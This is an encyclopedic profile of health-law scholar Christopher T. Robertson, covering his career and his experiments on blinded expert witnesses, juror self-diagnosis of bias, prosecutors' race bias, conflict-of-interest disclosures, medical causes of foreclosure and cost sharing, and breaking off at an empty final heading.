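# Christopher T. Robertson: career and empirical research in health law

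## Training in philosophy and law, and posts in Arizona and Boston

Christopher T. Robertson is an American professor of law and public health at Boston University. He studies people who have to act on medical or scientific facts they cannot check themselves, such as jurors in a malpractice trial or patients whose doctor takes money from a drug company. He works from cases and statutes, as law professors usually do, but in much of his work he also runs experiments in which he randomly varies one detail of a situation and looks at what people decide.

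Readers interested in medical AI are most likely to know Robertson from a 2023 survey experiment, in which he and five colleagues studied whether patients would let an AI system diagnose them. He had won a federal grant on patients' views of AI four years earlier. His current faculty biography, Boston University's *Christopher Robertson*, lists two 2026 papers in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, one on the first AI drug prescriber and the other on guidance for the responsible use of AI. It also lists AI second among his fields, after health law. A version from the fall of 2025 did not include AI among his fields, although he had been publishing on machine learning in health care since 2020. Most of his career came before his work on AI, and it began in philosophy.

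### Philosophy in Missouri

Robertson studied philosophy at Southeast Missouri State University and then earned a doctorate in the subject at Washington University in St. Louis. In his CV, Robertson (2025) dates the bachelor's degree to 1997 and the doctorate to 2003, while Harvard Law School's *Christopher T. Robertson* gives 1999 and 2004. Washington University supports the CV's date for the doctorate, listing him among its 2003 graduates. Harvard's page is also the outlier on the start date of a later fellowship, so the CV is probably the better guide to the bachelor's degree as well.

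His dissertation, *Global Political Justice* (2003), is about harm that crosses borders. It starts from the premises that any just set of institutions must prevent harm and that people in one state now often harm people in another. Robertson rejects theories that build global justice out of states alone, such as the one in John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*, because they leave out too many of those who cause harm and those who suffer it. He then turns to sovereignty, meaning a state's exclusive dominion over its territory. He considers the two best arguments for it to be that peoples should govern themselves and that individuals need protection from harm. Both depend on facts that hold only in some places, so neither can rule out law above the level of the state.

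Robertson proposes that supranational courts and similar bodies be created once there is enough solidarity across borders to keep them stable, much as solidarity within a nation makes its own legal institutions possible. He cites the International Criminal Court as an example of states acting together to build such a body and trust it. He argues that these institutions will at some point have to extend their jurisdiction to states that withhold consent. This is in tension with his condition, because a state's refusal is at least some evidence that the solidarity is missing. A defender could answer that the condition concerns solidarity among people, and that governments do not always represent them.

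Some of this work carried over into health law. Robertson continued to write about harm. His CV lists "Who is Really Hurt Anyway?" (2005), on patients who advertise for organ donors, and a 2022 article on what the harm principle implies for vaccination and the rationing of care in a pandemic. He also kept a preference for arguments that depend on checkable facts. The dissertation's case for sovereignty depends on actual conditions, and a philosopher who argues that way has a reason to start collecting data.

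Robertson's articles on organ donation suggest how his work moved from philosophy toward empirical research. His first bioethics piece, from 2004, was a short commentary on whether to frame organ donation as altruism or as cooperation. A longer article in 2007 had a "cooperative system" for transplantation in its title. In 2009 he published a commentary called "Why Intuitionism and Metaphysics Are Wrong for Health Law", and the title leaves little doubt that he meant to leave those parts of his training behind. By 2014 he was writing with David Yokum and Megan Wright, who both became regular coauthors, about how people perceive the efficacy, morality and politics of possible reforms, a question for surveys rather than philosophical argument.

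Robertson was teaching bioethics by 2004, as a visiting lecturer at Washington University. He lists an earlier bioethics course at Webster University, where he was an adjunct from 2001 to 2003. In an older CV, from 2018, he gave 2002 as the start of the Webster job and did not list the course.

### Harvard and mass tort litigation

Robertson received his law degree (JD) from Harvard Law School in 2007, according to both his CV and Harvard. He was still doing some paid work in philosophy in 2006, as a teaching fellow for the political philosopher Michael Sandel in courses on justice and on biotechnology and the genetic future.

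In the same year he got his first research money, from the law school dean's office, to find out why people lose their homes. He wrote "Get Sick, Get Out", an article on the medical causes of foreclosure, with Richard Egelhof and Michael Hoke. He finished it as a student fellow at the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's research center for health law policy, biotechnology and bioethics. According to the center's *Christopher T. Robertson*, the estimate that medical causes put 1.5 million people at risk of losing their homes drew national attention. Robertson returned to foreclosures in 2012 with a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity.

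After graduating, he held two jobs at once. From 2007 to 2012, according to his CV, he was trial and appellate counsel for groups of law firms in mass tort litigation. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue, and in a mass tort the same product or event, often a drug or medical device, has injured many people. These cases tend to depend on a scientific question, such as whether a drug caused heart attacks, and each side hires its own scientists to answer it.

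Meanwhile he had returned to the Petrie-Flom Center as an academic fellow. Robertson and the center date the fellowship 2008 to 2010, while Harvard's faculty page has 2009 to 2010. There he wrote an article on bias among expert witnesses in technical cases. As a remedy that litigants could adopt on their own, he proposed blinded experts, who form an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. In 2009 the center also gave him a grant to study how jurors decide malpractice cases. The subject of expert bias probably came from his law practice, where he worked with hired experts, though his CV does not connect the two.

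### Institutional epistemology

Robertson calls his subject "institutional epistemology". Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and when a person has good grounds for a belief. Institutional epistemology is the study of how law affects the decisions people make when the science is uncertain and the incentives are bad.

The problem arises when a person who cannot check expert advice has to rely on an adviser who profits from a particular answer. If the science were certain, or if the decision maker could check it, a biased adviser would do little damage because anyone could catch the error. If the adviser had nothing to gain, uncertainty would produce honest mistakes in both directions, which is a smaller problem than mistakes that all favor whoever is paying. Robertson gave a talk in 2017 on corruption in "chains of epistemic reliance", with doctors and witnesses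 as his cases. In one such chain, a juror relies on an expert who relies on published studies, and a company with a stake in the verdict may have paid for both the expert and the studies.

Law can act on such a chain at several points. It can require the expert or the doctor to disclose the money, or keep the expert from learning who is paying. It can also change the payments, or make someone liable for the harm caused by bad advice. Legal reasoning can't settle which of these works. A disclosure rule, for example, helps only if patients who read the disclosure respond sensibly, and they may ignore it or even trust the doctor more for being frank. Questions like these lead a legal scholar with Robertson's interests to run experiments.

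### Arizona, 2010 to 2020

The University of Arizona's law school hired Robertson in 2010. According to his CV, he was an associate professor until 2015, when he became a full professor with tenure and associate dean for research and innovation. (Harvard's page lists him as an associate professor for the whole decade, which the 2018 CV also contradicts.) He became the founding faculty chair of a program in regulatory science, the study of how agencies judge drugs and other products, and taught a course on it that was open to students of medicine, pharmacy, nursing and public health. He returned to Harvard as a visitor in 2013–2014 and held visiting posts at New York University in 2016 and the London School of Economics in 2018, where he taught a workshop on empirical methods.

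Two of Robertson's activities in these years relate directly to his research. He and Yokum ran the Law and Behavior Research Lab, a course in which law students, honors undergraduates and postdoctoral scholars carried out original experiments together. Yokum also coauthored several of his jury studies. For about ten years, Robertson also served on an academic medical center's clinical ethics committee, which advises on hard cases in the hospital.

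From 2010 Robertson also advised litigation teams in cases involving health care fraud, mortgage fraud and free speech, among other matters. In 2016 he became a founding partner of HUGO Analytics, which sold experimental jury research to litigators. Law firms preparing for trial want to know how jurors will react to an argument, or what a case is worth in a settlement, and have traditionally relied on experience and small focus groups. An experiment that randomly assigns many participants to different versions of the case can in principle show what effect a given argument has. Robertson, Yokum and Bernard Chao argued for this approach in two articles for lawyers and judges, one in 2018 on data analytics as a tool for settlement and one in 2024 on scientific jury experiments.

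Robertson's partnership in the company, which he dates from 2016 to 2024, is relevant to how one reads the jury studies. During those eight years he had a commercial interest in the idea that lawyers can learn about real jurors from experiments with mock ones, and he also published such experiments as a scholar. This is not evidence that the findings are wrong, and his first experiment on blinded experts, from 2012, predates the company. But it is the sort of interest that readers of Robertson's own work learn to ask about. He was open about the tie. Boston University's *Christopher Robertson Joins BU Law*, the announcement of his next appointment, describes him as working with litigators "through his firm, Hugo Analytics".

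### Boston since 2020

Robertson published *Exposed*, a book on the gaps in American health insurance, in 2019. He moved to Boston University in 2020 as a tenured professor and N. Neal Pike Scholar in Health and Disability Law, and gained a second appointment, in the School of Public Health, in 2022. He was interim associate dean for graduate and international programs in 2021–2022 and then associate dean for strategic initiatives.

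He also joined the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law, the Restatements, influence courts. Robertson dates his election to 2023 and Harvard dates it to June 2024. The institute's *Christopher T. Robertson* has no year that would settle the difference. He says he has advised the institute's project on medical liability, which covers malpractice, since 2023.

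Outside health law, his largest project is JD-Next, an online course and exam that prepares students for law school and predicts how well they will do there. In 2023 the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, cleared them to use the exam in admissions, according to the American Law Institute. Aspen Publishing, for which Robertson consults, now owns the program. Harvard Law School says more than 60 law schools use it.

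In the fall of 2025 Robertson was on leave at Harvard as the Samuel Williston Visiting Professor of Law, teaching courses on torts and on science for lawyers. Boston University's 2026 biography still lists him as a tenured law professor with the same chair and the same post in public health. The only change is that it now describes his associate deanships in the past tense.

### Legal and research terms

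Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a person or company whose negligence harms someone is liable for that harm, which usually means paying compensation. Medical malpractice is negligence by a doctor or other health professional that injures a patient. To decide whether a doctor was negligent, a court compares the treatment with the standard of care, which is the level of care that the law requires of a doctor. Researchers can rarely experiment on real trials, so they recruit mock jurors, who read or watch a staged case and give a verdict. In a vignette experiment, participants respond to a short story set outside the courtroom, and the researchers vary its details at random. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the varied detail caused the difference. A field experiment also assigns people to groups at random, but it takes place in a real setting such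 as a clinic, where the decisions have consequences. Some studies report their results as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, so that 1 means no difference. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in one group accept a treatment, and 20 of 100 in the other. The odds are 40 to 60 and 20 to 80, or about 0.67 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is about 2.7, although the acceptance rate is only twice as high.

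## Experiments on juries, expert witnesses and bias

In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) argued that when litigants pick and pay their own experts, both sides' experts look like hired guns, and fact finders (the jurors, judges or arbitrators who decide the facts) too often reach the wrong conclusion as a result. Wrong verdicts leave some injured people without compensation and weaken the deterrent to carelessness.

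Robertson traces the bias to three sources. Lawyers select experts they expect to agree with them, experts who know which side they are on tend to drift toward it, and they keep getting work only as long as their opinions are favorable. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) describes a study of asbestos lawsuits in which radiologists working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9 percent of the time, while a panel of "independent" radiologists found them 4.5 percent of the time. Robertson and Yokum point out that defense lawyers had retained that panel. The gap therefore measures how much the two sides' experts disagreed and doesn't establish how accurate either side was.

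Cross-examination does not help much, because each side can accuse the other's expert of bias. Hearing one expert from each side can also make a settled question look open. Even if 95 of 100 specialists would reject a claim, jurors still hear one expert for it and one against. Judges can appoint neutral experts but almost never do, and a single court-appointed expert may be wrong.

### How blinding works

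Robertson's alternative leaves the choice with the litigants. He restated it in a 2014 reply to a critic (*The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*). One side decides, alone and in confidence, to ask for a blinded opinion. Its lawyer pays an intermediary in advance and hands over a question, the case file and an hourly rate. The intermediary picks an expert, for example at random, from a list of qualified people willing to work at that rate, and passes on the question and file without naming the client. The expert writes a report, which the intermediary returns to the lawyer.

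If the report helps, the lawyer can use it. The intermediary then reveals the expert's name, and the expert agrees to testify. The expert now knows who is paying, but has already put the main opinion in writing. If the report does not help, the lawyer can set it aside and hire an ordinary expert, or settle. The work product doctrine, which protects a lawyer's case preparation from the other side, should keep the discarded report secret, so Robertson called the procedure a "no-risk" strategy for litigants.

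A party could defeat the purpose of blinding by ordering reports until one was favorable, so Robertson requires anyone who presents a blinded expert at trial to disclose every other blinded opinion they obtained on the same question. He thinks the existing rules on waiving work product protection already imply this duty. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide for litigators adapted from his research, allows only one blinded expert and requires the intermediary to sign an affidavit that there was no other.

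Under either version, a party can still withhold an unfavorable blinded opinion and call a hired gun, without the jurors learning that a neutral expert disagreed. Robertson accepts this because few lawyers would order an opinion that they might have to give to their opponent. He relies on the opponent to order a blinded opinion too. Suppose that blinded experts are wrong 5 percent of the time, a rate he uses for illustration, that their errors are independent, and that each side gets one opinion. Only the side that is right will have a blinded expert to present in about 90 percent of cases, and only the side that is wrong will have one in 0.25 percent. In the rest, both sides have one or neither does, so blinding doesn't help the jury tell which side is right. If only the side that is wrong tries the procedure, the jury will hear from two hired guns 95 percent of the time, just as it would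 have without blinding.

The lawyer still chooses what goes into the file. A one-sided file could bias the expert's opinion or let her guess who the client is. Under the Civil Jury Project's guide, the expert confirms that she has all the information she needs, but this helps only if she can tell what is missing.

### Gelbach's critique

Jonah Gelbach, then a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that disclosure would stop parties from ordering several blinded opinions. In *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (2014), he compares the practice to repeating a soil test. If a test wrongly reports contamination 5 percent of the time, a party that wants to show contamination and pays for 15 tests of clean soil has a better than even chance of getting at least one positive result. Gelbach calls doing the same with expert witnesses "expert mining".

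Disclosure lets jurors discount the favorable result, but Gelbach shows that mining can still help a plaintiff. In his example, the test reports contamination in 5 percent of clean samples and misses it in 20 percent of contaminated ones. A fact finder who starts at even odds sees one positive and one negative result. The probability of that pair, in a given order, is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, if the soil is clean and 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, if it is contaminated. The probability that the soil is clean therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.16), or about 23 percent. A plaintiff with an unfavorable first result might thus gain from buying a second test, even if both results must be disclosed.

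Courts would also have to exclude every expert after the first to eliminate mining. Gelbach was not sure they should, because more opinions could make the fact finder more accurate if they were openly disclosed.

Robertson replied that lawyers seldom draw experts at random and try again, because each new expert is expensive and they can usually tell in advance who will agree with them. He cited a study of doctors who frequently testify about neurological birth injuries, in which only 21 percent came close to dividing their cases evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. A rule that counts experts, or bars all but the first, does not stop a lawyer from picking a favorable one on the first try. This seems correct, and it is a good reason to worry about how lawyers select experts in general, not only about repeated draws.

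He also argued that courts rarely have error rates like those in the soil example. Nobody knows how often doctors are wrong when they testify that a colleague met the standard of care, let alone how often they are wrong in each direction. Gelbach had conceded that his analysis would need changes for malpractice cases, though he thought the basic points might carry over. Robertson has suggested that in some fields, such as radiology, several experts could review the disputed case alongside cases with known answers, which would give something like an error rate for that case.

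Robertson's main answer was that a party with an unfavorable blinded opinion would do better to hide it and hire an ordinary expert than to buy another blinded opinion. A second blinded expert will probably agree with the first. On Gelbach's own numbers, a plaintiff whose first opinion is unfavorable has only about an 18 percent chance of a favorable second one. But the plaintiff risks only the fee, since he can hide both opinions if the second is also unfavorable, and in a case worth millions an 18 percent chance may justify that fee. The better choice depends on whether jurors are more impressed by two blinded experts who disagree or by one ordinary expert. Robertson thinks the ordinary expert would usually do better, which is plausible, but his 2012 experiment did not make that comparison. He and Gelbach agree that jurors who see all the blinded opinions will not be misled by the selection.

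### The 2012 experiment

Litigants have a reason to use blinded experts only if jurors care about blinding. Robertson and David Yokum showed a national sample of 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. They randomly varied whether the video presented one of the experts or neither as blinded. They also varied whether the judge gave a special instruction explaining blinding.

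When neither expert was blinded, 46 percent of the jurors found negligence, even though Robertson and Yokum had written negligent care into the case. They interpreted this as reluctance among jurors to hold doctors liable. Jurors rated a blinded expert as significantly more credible, whichever side the expert testified for. A blinded expert also roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that side. From the 46 percent baseline, doubling the odds would mean that about 63 percent of jurors found negligence when the plaintiff's expert was blinded, and about 30 percent when the defense's expert was.

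Damages moved in the same directions, by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum attribute this to hedging by jurors. A juror who is not quite sure that the doctor was negligent may find for the patient but award less, and a blinded expert makes the juror surer. In principle, doubts about liability should not reduce the award once a juror has found negligence, but the result suggests that they do in ordinary verdicts.

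The 2010 proposal called for judges to tell jurors how blinded experts differ from hired guns. Robertson and Yokum concluded that a blinded expert may be worth hiring even if the judge never explains this. That matters in practice because a party can hire an intermediary on its own but can't make a judge give a new instruction.

The experiment measured how persuasive jurors found blinded experts. The doctor in the staged case had been negligent, so a blinded expert for the patient moved jurors toward the right verdict, while one for the doctor moved them away from it. Robertson's argument that blinding improves verdicts therefore also depends on experts being right more often when they don't know the client. He has good reasons to believe they are, but this experiment could not test that because it assigned the blinded label at random.

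Watching an online video also differs a good deal from sitting through a trial. Real jurors may sit for days, and their verdict binds real people. They would also hear the opposing lawyer attack the blinding, perhaps by asking who supplied the file or whether the intermediary depends on repeat customers. The Civil Jury Project's guide says that a blinded expert is worth about $175,000 in a half-million-dollar case, but the guide is promoting the practice and its figure comes from mock jurors, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

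### Deliberating juries and criminal cases

Wright, Robertson and Yokum (2016), in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, had civil mock juries deliberate, as real juries do, to see whether blinding would still matter. Jurors again considered the blinded expert more credible, and blinding had very substantial effects on the discussion. But jurors also spent much of their time on other facts of the case and on competing cultural values. An expert's neutrality was one consideration among several, and it will not necessarily resolve jurors' disagreements about, for example, whether people should sue their doctors.

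The same chapter reports an experiment on a criminal trial. A blinded defense expert made mock jurors more likely to vote not guilty, but a blinded prosecution expert had no similar effect. One possible reason is the burden of proof. A credible defense expert may be enough to create reasonable doubt, while a prosecutor with a credible expert still has to prove everything else. Another possible reason is that jurors already regard the state's experts as neutral. The civil finding that blinding helps whichever side uses it does not extend to prosecutors, who on this evidence would gain little at trial from it.

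### Whether jurors can judge their own bias

Before a trial, judges and lawyers question potential jurors to screen for bias. They usually ask anyone who has read about the case or knows a party whether they can still be fair, and those who say yes will probably stay. In 2019 Robertson, Yokum and Palmer tested whether these answers help identify biased jurors, in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*. Yokum, like Robertson, was a cofounder of HUGO Analytics.

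Half of the mock jurors read an inadmissible news article that was very negative about the defendant, and the other half read an irrelevant one. All of them answered questions, drawn from Supreme Court guidance, about whether they could be impartial, then watched a 32-minute video of a malpractice trial and gave their verdicts. The researchers removed everyone who had admitted bias and checked whether the article's effect went away, as it should if people know when they are biased.

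The negative article biased the jurors, leading to more verdicts against the defendant and higher awards for pain and suffering. But the vast majority of jurors said they could be fair, and those who read the negative article were no more likely to admit bias than those who read the irrelevant one. Jurors who admitted bias were no more likely to find negligence than those who denied it. After the screening, readers of the negative article still gave much higher awards.

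So few people admitted bias that comparing their verdicts with everyone else's is a weak test. A damaging article left the rate of admissions unchanged, which is more telling. Gordon's separate dissertation, *Improving the Accuracy of Juror Self-Reports of Bias During Rehabilitation*, also describes jurors' reports of their own impartiality as largely inaccurate.

Robertson and his coauthors also asked whether *other* jurors would be biased by the same article. Many more people said yes, perhaps too many for a court to excuse. But people who had read the irrelevant article also suspected others of bias more readily than themselves, and the researchers could not confirm that this question identified biased jurors any better than asking jurors about themselves. They suggest that courts might exclude anyone with an obvious source of bias, such as having seen the coverage. They tested only news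 coverage as a source of bias, and real jurors may be better or worse at judging themselves.

### Answering a damages demand

The amount a plaintiff's lawyer asks for influences what jurors award, whatever the evidence. Psychologists call this anchoring. If defense lawyers suggest a lower figure, jurors may take it as an admission that the client is liable, but if they suggest none, jurors hear only the plaintiff's figure. In 2016 Robertson, Yokum, John Campbell and Bernard Chao published an experiment on this choice.

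Mock jurors saw one of six versions of a shortened malpractice trial. The plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for pain and suffering and similar losses, and the defense ignored the figure, attacked it as outrageous, or argued that any award should be only $50,000. The researchers then used a computer simulation to combine individual verdicts into jury verdicts, without accounting for how deliberation might have changed jurors' minds.

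Asking for $5 million made jurors slightly less likely to find the doctor liable, but it raised awards so much that the average value of the case, including the cases the plaintiff lost, still went up. None of the three defense replies effectively countered the $5 million demand. When the plaintiff asked for $250,000, the choice of reply made some difference. Offering $50,000 did not make a finding of liability more likely, contrary to what many defense lawyers fear. An article in CLM, a magazine for the insurance defense industry, cites the study while advising lawyers to give their own number early and often. The experiment supports the view that this is safe, but gives little reason to expect it to work against a very high demand.

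### Race, class and prosecutors

Blinding might also help when the concern is an official's own prejudice. In 2015, Sah, Robertson and Baughman proposed hiding defendants' race from prosecutors wherever feasible (*Blinding prosecutors to defendants' race*). They argued that unconscious bias can affect which charges prosecutors choose and how they negotiate pleas.

In *Race and Class* (2019), Robertson, Baughman and Wright then looked for this bias in a vignette experiment with 467 working prosecutors from across the United States. All read police reports about the same hypothetical crime. In four versions, the suspect was either black or white and either a fast-food worker or an accountant. A fifth version left out race and class, as a blinded file would. The researchers recorded whether each prosecutor charged a felony, whether they would seek a fine or imprisonment, and the size of the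 fine or length of the sentence.

Neither race nor class had a detectable effect on these decisions. In the University of Utah College of Law's *Baughman Co-Authors Study on Prosecutors' Race and Class Biases* (2020), Robertson said the result surprised the researchers. He suggested this was because prosecutors had been under scrutiny for some time and were working hard to avoid bias. He concluded that they were "not substantially biased" and that reforms elsewhere, such as in education or sentencing, might do more to reduce racial disparities.

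That conclusion may be a little strong for one hypothetical case. *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion*, a 2022 follow-up by Wright, Baughman and Robertson, reports that some prosecutors dismissed the case outright while others wanted months or years of incarceration. When responses vary this much, a modest effect of race is hard to detect even with 467 people. Prosecutors may also be more careful in a study than at work. By contrast, Sloan's *Racial Bias by Prosecutors* (2019) found an effect in real cases. It used nearly random case assignments in a large American city and found that having a prosecutor of a different race from the defendant raised the likelihood of conviction for property crimes by 5 percentage points. Sloan studied convictions rather than charging decisions, so both results could be right.

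Robertson still favors blinding prosecutors because, he argues, race is often irrelevant to their work once the police have made an arrest. Shaffer (2023), in *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, objects that blinding could make disparities worse, because some prosecutors offset bias from earlier stages, such as policing, which they can't do without knowing the defendant's race. A study of hypothetical charging decisions cannot resolve this serious objection, because the earlier bias enters before the prosecutor sees the file. California passed a law requiring race-blind charging by 2025. Researchers there and in New York registered a randomized trial, *Blind Justice*, of an algorithm that removes race-related information from incident reports, partly to find out how the change affects Black and Hispanic people.

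## Studies of doctors, patients and medical costs, and the case for changing the law

Like juries, doctors and patients rely on experts with a financial stake in the answer. Doctors learn about new drugs largely from trials that the manufacturers fund, and many patients see doctors who take money from the same companies. The usual remedy is to disclose these financial ties. Robertson worked on two randomized studies of how people respond to such disclosures, one with doctors and one with patients.

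### Disclosing who paid

Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School led the study of doctors, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), with Robertson and seven others. They sent abstracts of invented trials of made-up drugs to 503 board-certified internists, and 269 replied. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the design. Each physician read three abstracts about drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes or angina. The researchers randomly varied the trial's rigor (high, medium or low) and its funding, which came from a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main government funder of American medical research), or no named source. Every physician saw all three levels of rigor and all three kinds of funding.

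The physicians noticed the differences in rigor and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in the most rigorous trials. But they also rated industry-funded trials lower, whatever their rigor. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in an industry-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial, as Blue reported in *Physicians much less willing to prescribe drugs tested in pharmaceutical-industry funded trials* (2012). Robertson told Blue that this was "a crisis in confidence". Industry funds most biomedical research, so doctors who distrust its trials often have no other evidence to rely on, and good drugs reach patients more slowly.

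Kesselheim, Robertson and their coauthors wrote, in a passage that the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes, that rigor should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility. A physician blogging for the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the study, disagreed. In *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), he pointed out that a company can run a large, randomized, blinded trial and still mislead in ways that don't show in an abstract. It might compare its drug with a weak alternative, replace the planned outcome with a more flattering one, or never publish its other trials.

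If the abstract hides these choices, it makes sense to discount a trial's results somewhat, even when the trial looks excellent. Rigorous methods prevent some kinds of bias, so one might still expect a smaller discount for better trials. Determining how large the discount should be requires evidence from real industry trials, which an experiment with invented ones can't provide.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The physicians knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure, so they may have reacted more strongly than they would at work. In a later randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosing industry funding did not change how they judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*,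 also found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence. Doctors may say they distrust industry research but overlook the funding disclosure when they read.

For *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021), Susannah Rose, Robertson and seven colleagues tested disclosure in appointment-reminder letters to 1,903 outpatients at a large American academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. All the patients were due to see a physician who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Randomly chosen patients got a letter that disclosed these ties, and some of those letters also explained the risks or benefits of such relationships. The other patients got no disclosure.

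Patients who received the disclosure were no more likely to cancel or miss the appointment. Of the 1,276 patients who attended, 867 answered a survey afterward. The disclosure significantly improved patients' knowledge of their physician's finances but made no significant difference to their trust in the physician or the hospital. It also did not matter whether the letter explained the risks or the benefits. Rose and colleagues concluded that mailed disclosures educate patients but "cannot be a panacea" if the aim is for patients to allow for possible bias.

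This is better evidence than a survey about an imaginary doctor, because the patients had real appointments at stake. It is also a hard test for disclosure, because they had already chosen a doctor and booked a visit, and finding another takes time. They also rated their trust after meeting the physician, when a good appointment could have restored any trust lost because of the letter. Disclosure might have more effect if it arrived while patients were still choosing a doctor.

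The doctors discounted for disclosed payments and the patients apparently did not, but the setting may explain some of the difference, because only the doctors were answering hypothetical questions. Both studies point to the same weakness in disclosure. Knowing about a payment doesn't tell anyone how far it has distorted the advice, so even the doctors had to guess how much to discount.

Kesselheim, Robertson and their coauthors also wanted companies to stop reporting results selectively, open their protocols and data, and let independent reviewers check the outcomes. Robertson extended his work on blinded experts to research funding in a 2016 chapter with Marc Rodwin on "money blinding" as a solution to industry influence.

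### Medical causes of foreclosure

Patients also have to pay for the care their doctors recommend. In "Get Sick, Get Out" (2008), the foreclosure study he worked on as a law student, Robertson and his coauthors challenged the usual view that loose lending, irresponsible borrowers, a flat housing market and rising interest rates caused the crisis. They surveyed homeowners in California, Florida, Illinois and New Jersey who were in the first stage of foreclosure in November 2006.

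Forty-nine percent of respondents said that a medical problem was part of the cause. They mentioned illness or injury (32 percent), lost work (27 percent), unmanageable medical bills (23 percent) and caring for sick relatives (14 percent), often in combination. The researchers also asked about events that were less open to the respondent's interpretation. In the previous two years, 37 percent had paid more than $2,000 in medical bills out of pocket, and 30 percent had lost at least two weeks of work to illness or injury. Sixty-nine percent had at least one sign of medical trouble, counting the self-reported causes, these events, current disability and borrowing against the home to pay medical bills. The widely reported estimate of 1.5 million people at risk is based on the assumption that the pattern in the four states held nationwide.

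According to Policy Cents' *Health Insurance as a Personal Finance Issue?* (2008), the researchers wrote to about 2,000 borrowers, and only about 128 answered, or 7 percent of those with valid addresses. The researchers offered some evidence that the people who answered resembled those who didn't. But if homeowners with medical problems were twice as likely to reply, the 49 percent in the sample would correspond to only about a third of all the homeowners. In PNHP's *Medical causes of home mortgage foreclosures*, Don McCanne, a doctor, noted that the researchers called their results preliminary.

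A larger sample would not have settled what caused the foreclosures. People may prefer to attribute a foreclosure to illness because they would be blamed less for it than for overspending. Reports of bills and lost work are less open to this problem, but the study had no comparison group of homeowners who had kept up their payments. If 30 percent of those homeowners had also paid more than $2,000 in medical bills, the 37 percent among those in foreclosure would be weak evidence that medical bills caused the foreclosures.

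Several causes can also combine. Health Policy and Market (2008) quotes the researchers describing a "perfect storm" in which a few thousand dollars of bills, a few weeks off work and perhaps a divorce together pushed a family into foreclosure. A respondent in that position can truthfully name the illness as a cause without knowing whether the family would have kept the house if nobody had been sick. Medical problems could also be a cause of half of all foreclosures without explaining why foreclosures were rising. They would explain the rise only if Americans had become much sicker, or their bills much harder to pay, within a few years.

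Robertson returned to the subject with Christina Cutshaw, Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein in *Medical Causes and Consequences of Home Foreclosures* (2016). They surveyed 90 households in foreclosure in Maricopa County, Arizona, twice, about five months apart. This time 57 percent identified a medical cause. The median household had an income of $3,000 a month and a mortgage payment of $1,350, which left little money for a hospital bill. At the second survey, 46 percent said that foreclosure had made their health worse. Illness and foreclosure can therefore each contribute to the other, which is another reason why finding them together does not show which came first. This study had no comparison group either.

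Most of the homeowners in the 2008 study had health insurance but still ran into medical debt or lost income, a finding that influenced Robertson's later work. Only 17 percent were uninsured, according to CBS News, and in Arizona the figure was 10 percent. The 2008 article proposed a legal pause in foreclosure during a temporary medical crisis and insurance to carry homeowners through it. It also called for health insurance without large deductibles (the amount patients must pay each year before coverage begins) or copayments (fixed charges for a visit or prescription).

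### *Exposed* and the case against cost sharing

Robertson developed that last proposal into a book, *Exposed* (2019). Economists defend deductibles and copayments as a check on moral hazard, the tendency of people to use more care when someone else is paying. They expect patients who pay part of the cost to skip treatment that isn't worth the price. Robertson objects that patients often can't tell which treatment that is. They go to a doctor because they lack the knowledge to decide alone, and having to pay doesn't give them that knowledge. As a result, he argues, they give up valuable care along with wasteful care, and the cost falls on people who are already sick. In the Arizona study, more than half of the households had delayed or skipped a medical visit they needed.

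He also questions how much of the extra spending under insurance is waste. A person without coverage may forgo a $100,000 treatment because it isn't worth $100,000 to them, or because they don't have $100,000. Only the first case supports the economists' argument. Robertson, Andy Yuan, Wendan Zhang and Keith Joiner tried to separate the two in survey experiments published in 2020. They compared ordinary insurance with a cash payment that respondents could spend on the treatment or keep. Most or all of the extra spending occurred even when respondents could keep the cash, which suggests that insurance mainly gave people access to care they valued. The illnesses and money were hypothetical, though, and people may find it easier to turn down hypothetical cash than real cash.

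Where cost sharing remains, *Exposed* recommends scaling it to what patients can afford and making doctors and hospitals responsible for telling patients the cost. A $5,000 deductible is 10% of a $50,000 income but 1% of a $500,000 income, so it can bankrupt one family and go unnoticed by another.

Robertson had earlier proposed a "split benefit", which he and colleagues tested in a randomized experiment in 2014. The insurer would give the patient part of the price of a very expensive treatment in cash, and the patient could put it toward the treatment or keep it and go without. Robertson therefore accepts that prices can discourage low-value care, but he objects to making patients risk their own savings. Under a split benefit, though, poor patients would be the most tempted to give up a treatment they need.

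The best evidence against Robertson comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to plans with different levels of cost sharing in the 1970s. Families who had to pay more used considerably less care, and their health was about the same on average. If that still holds, full coverage would raise premiums for little benefit. But the families cut effective and ineffective care alike, as one would expect from Robertson's argument, and some poor participants with high blood pressure did worse. RAND also capped each family's payments at a share of its income, so the results are better evidence for the scaled cost sharing that Robertson would accept than for the flat deductibles he criticizes.

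### The new malpractice standard

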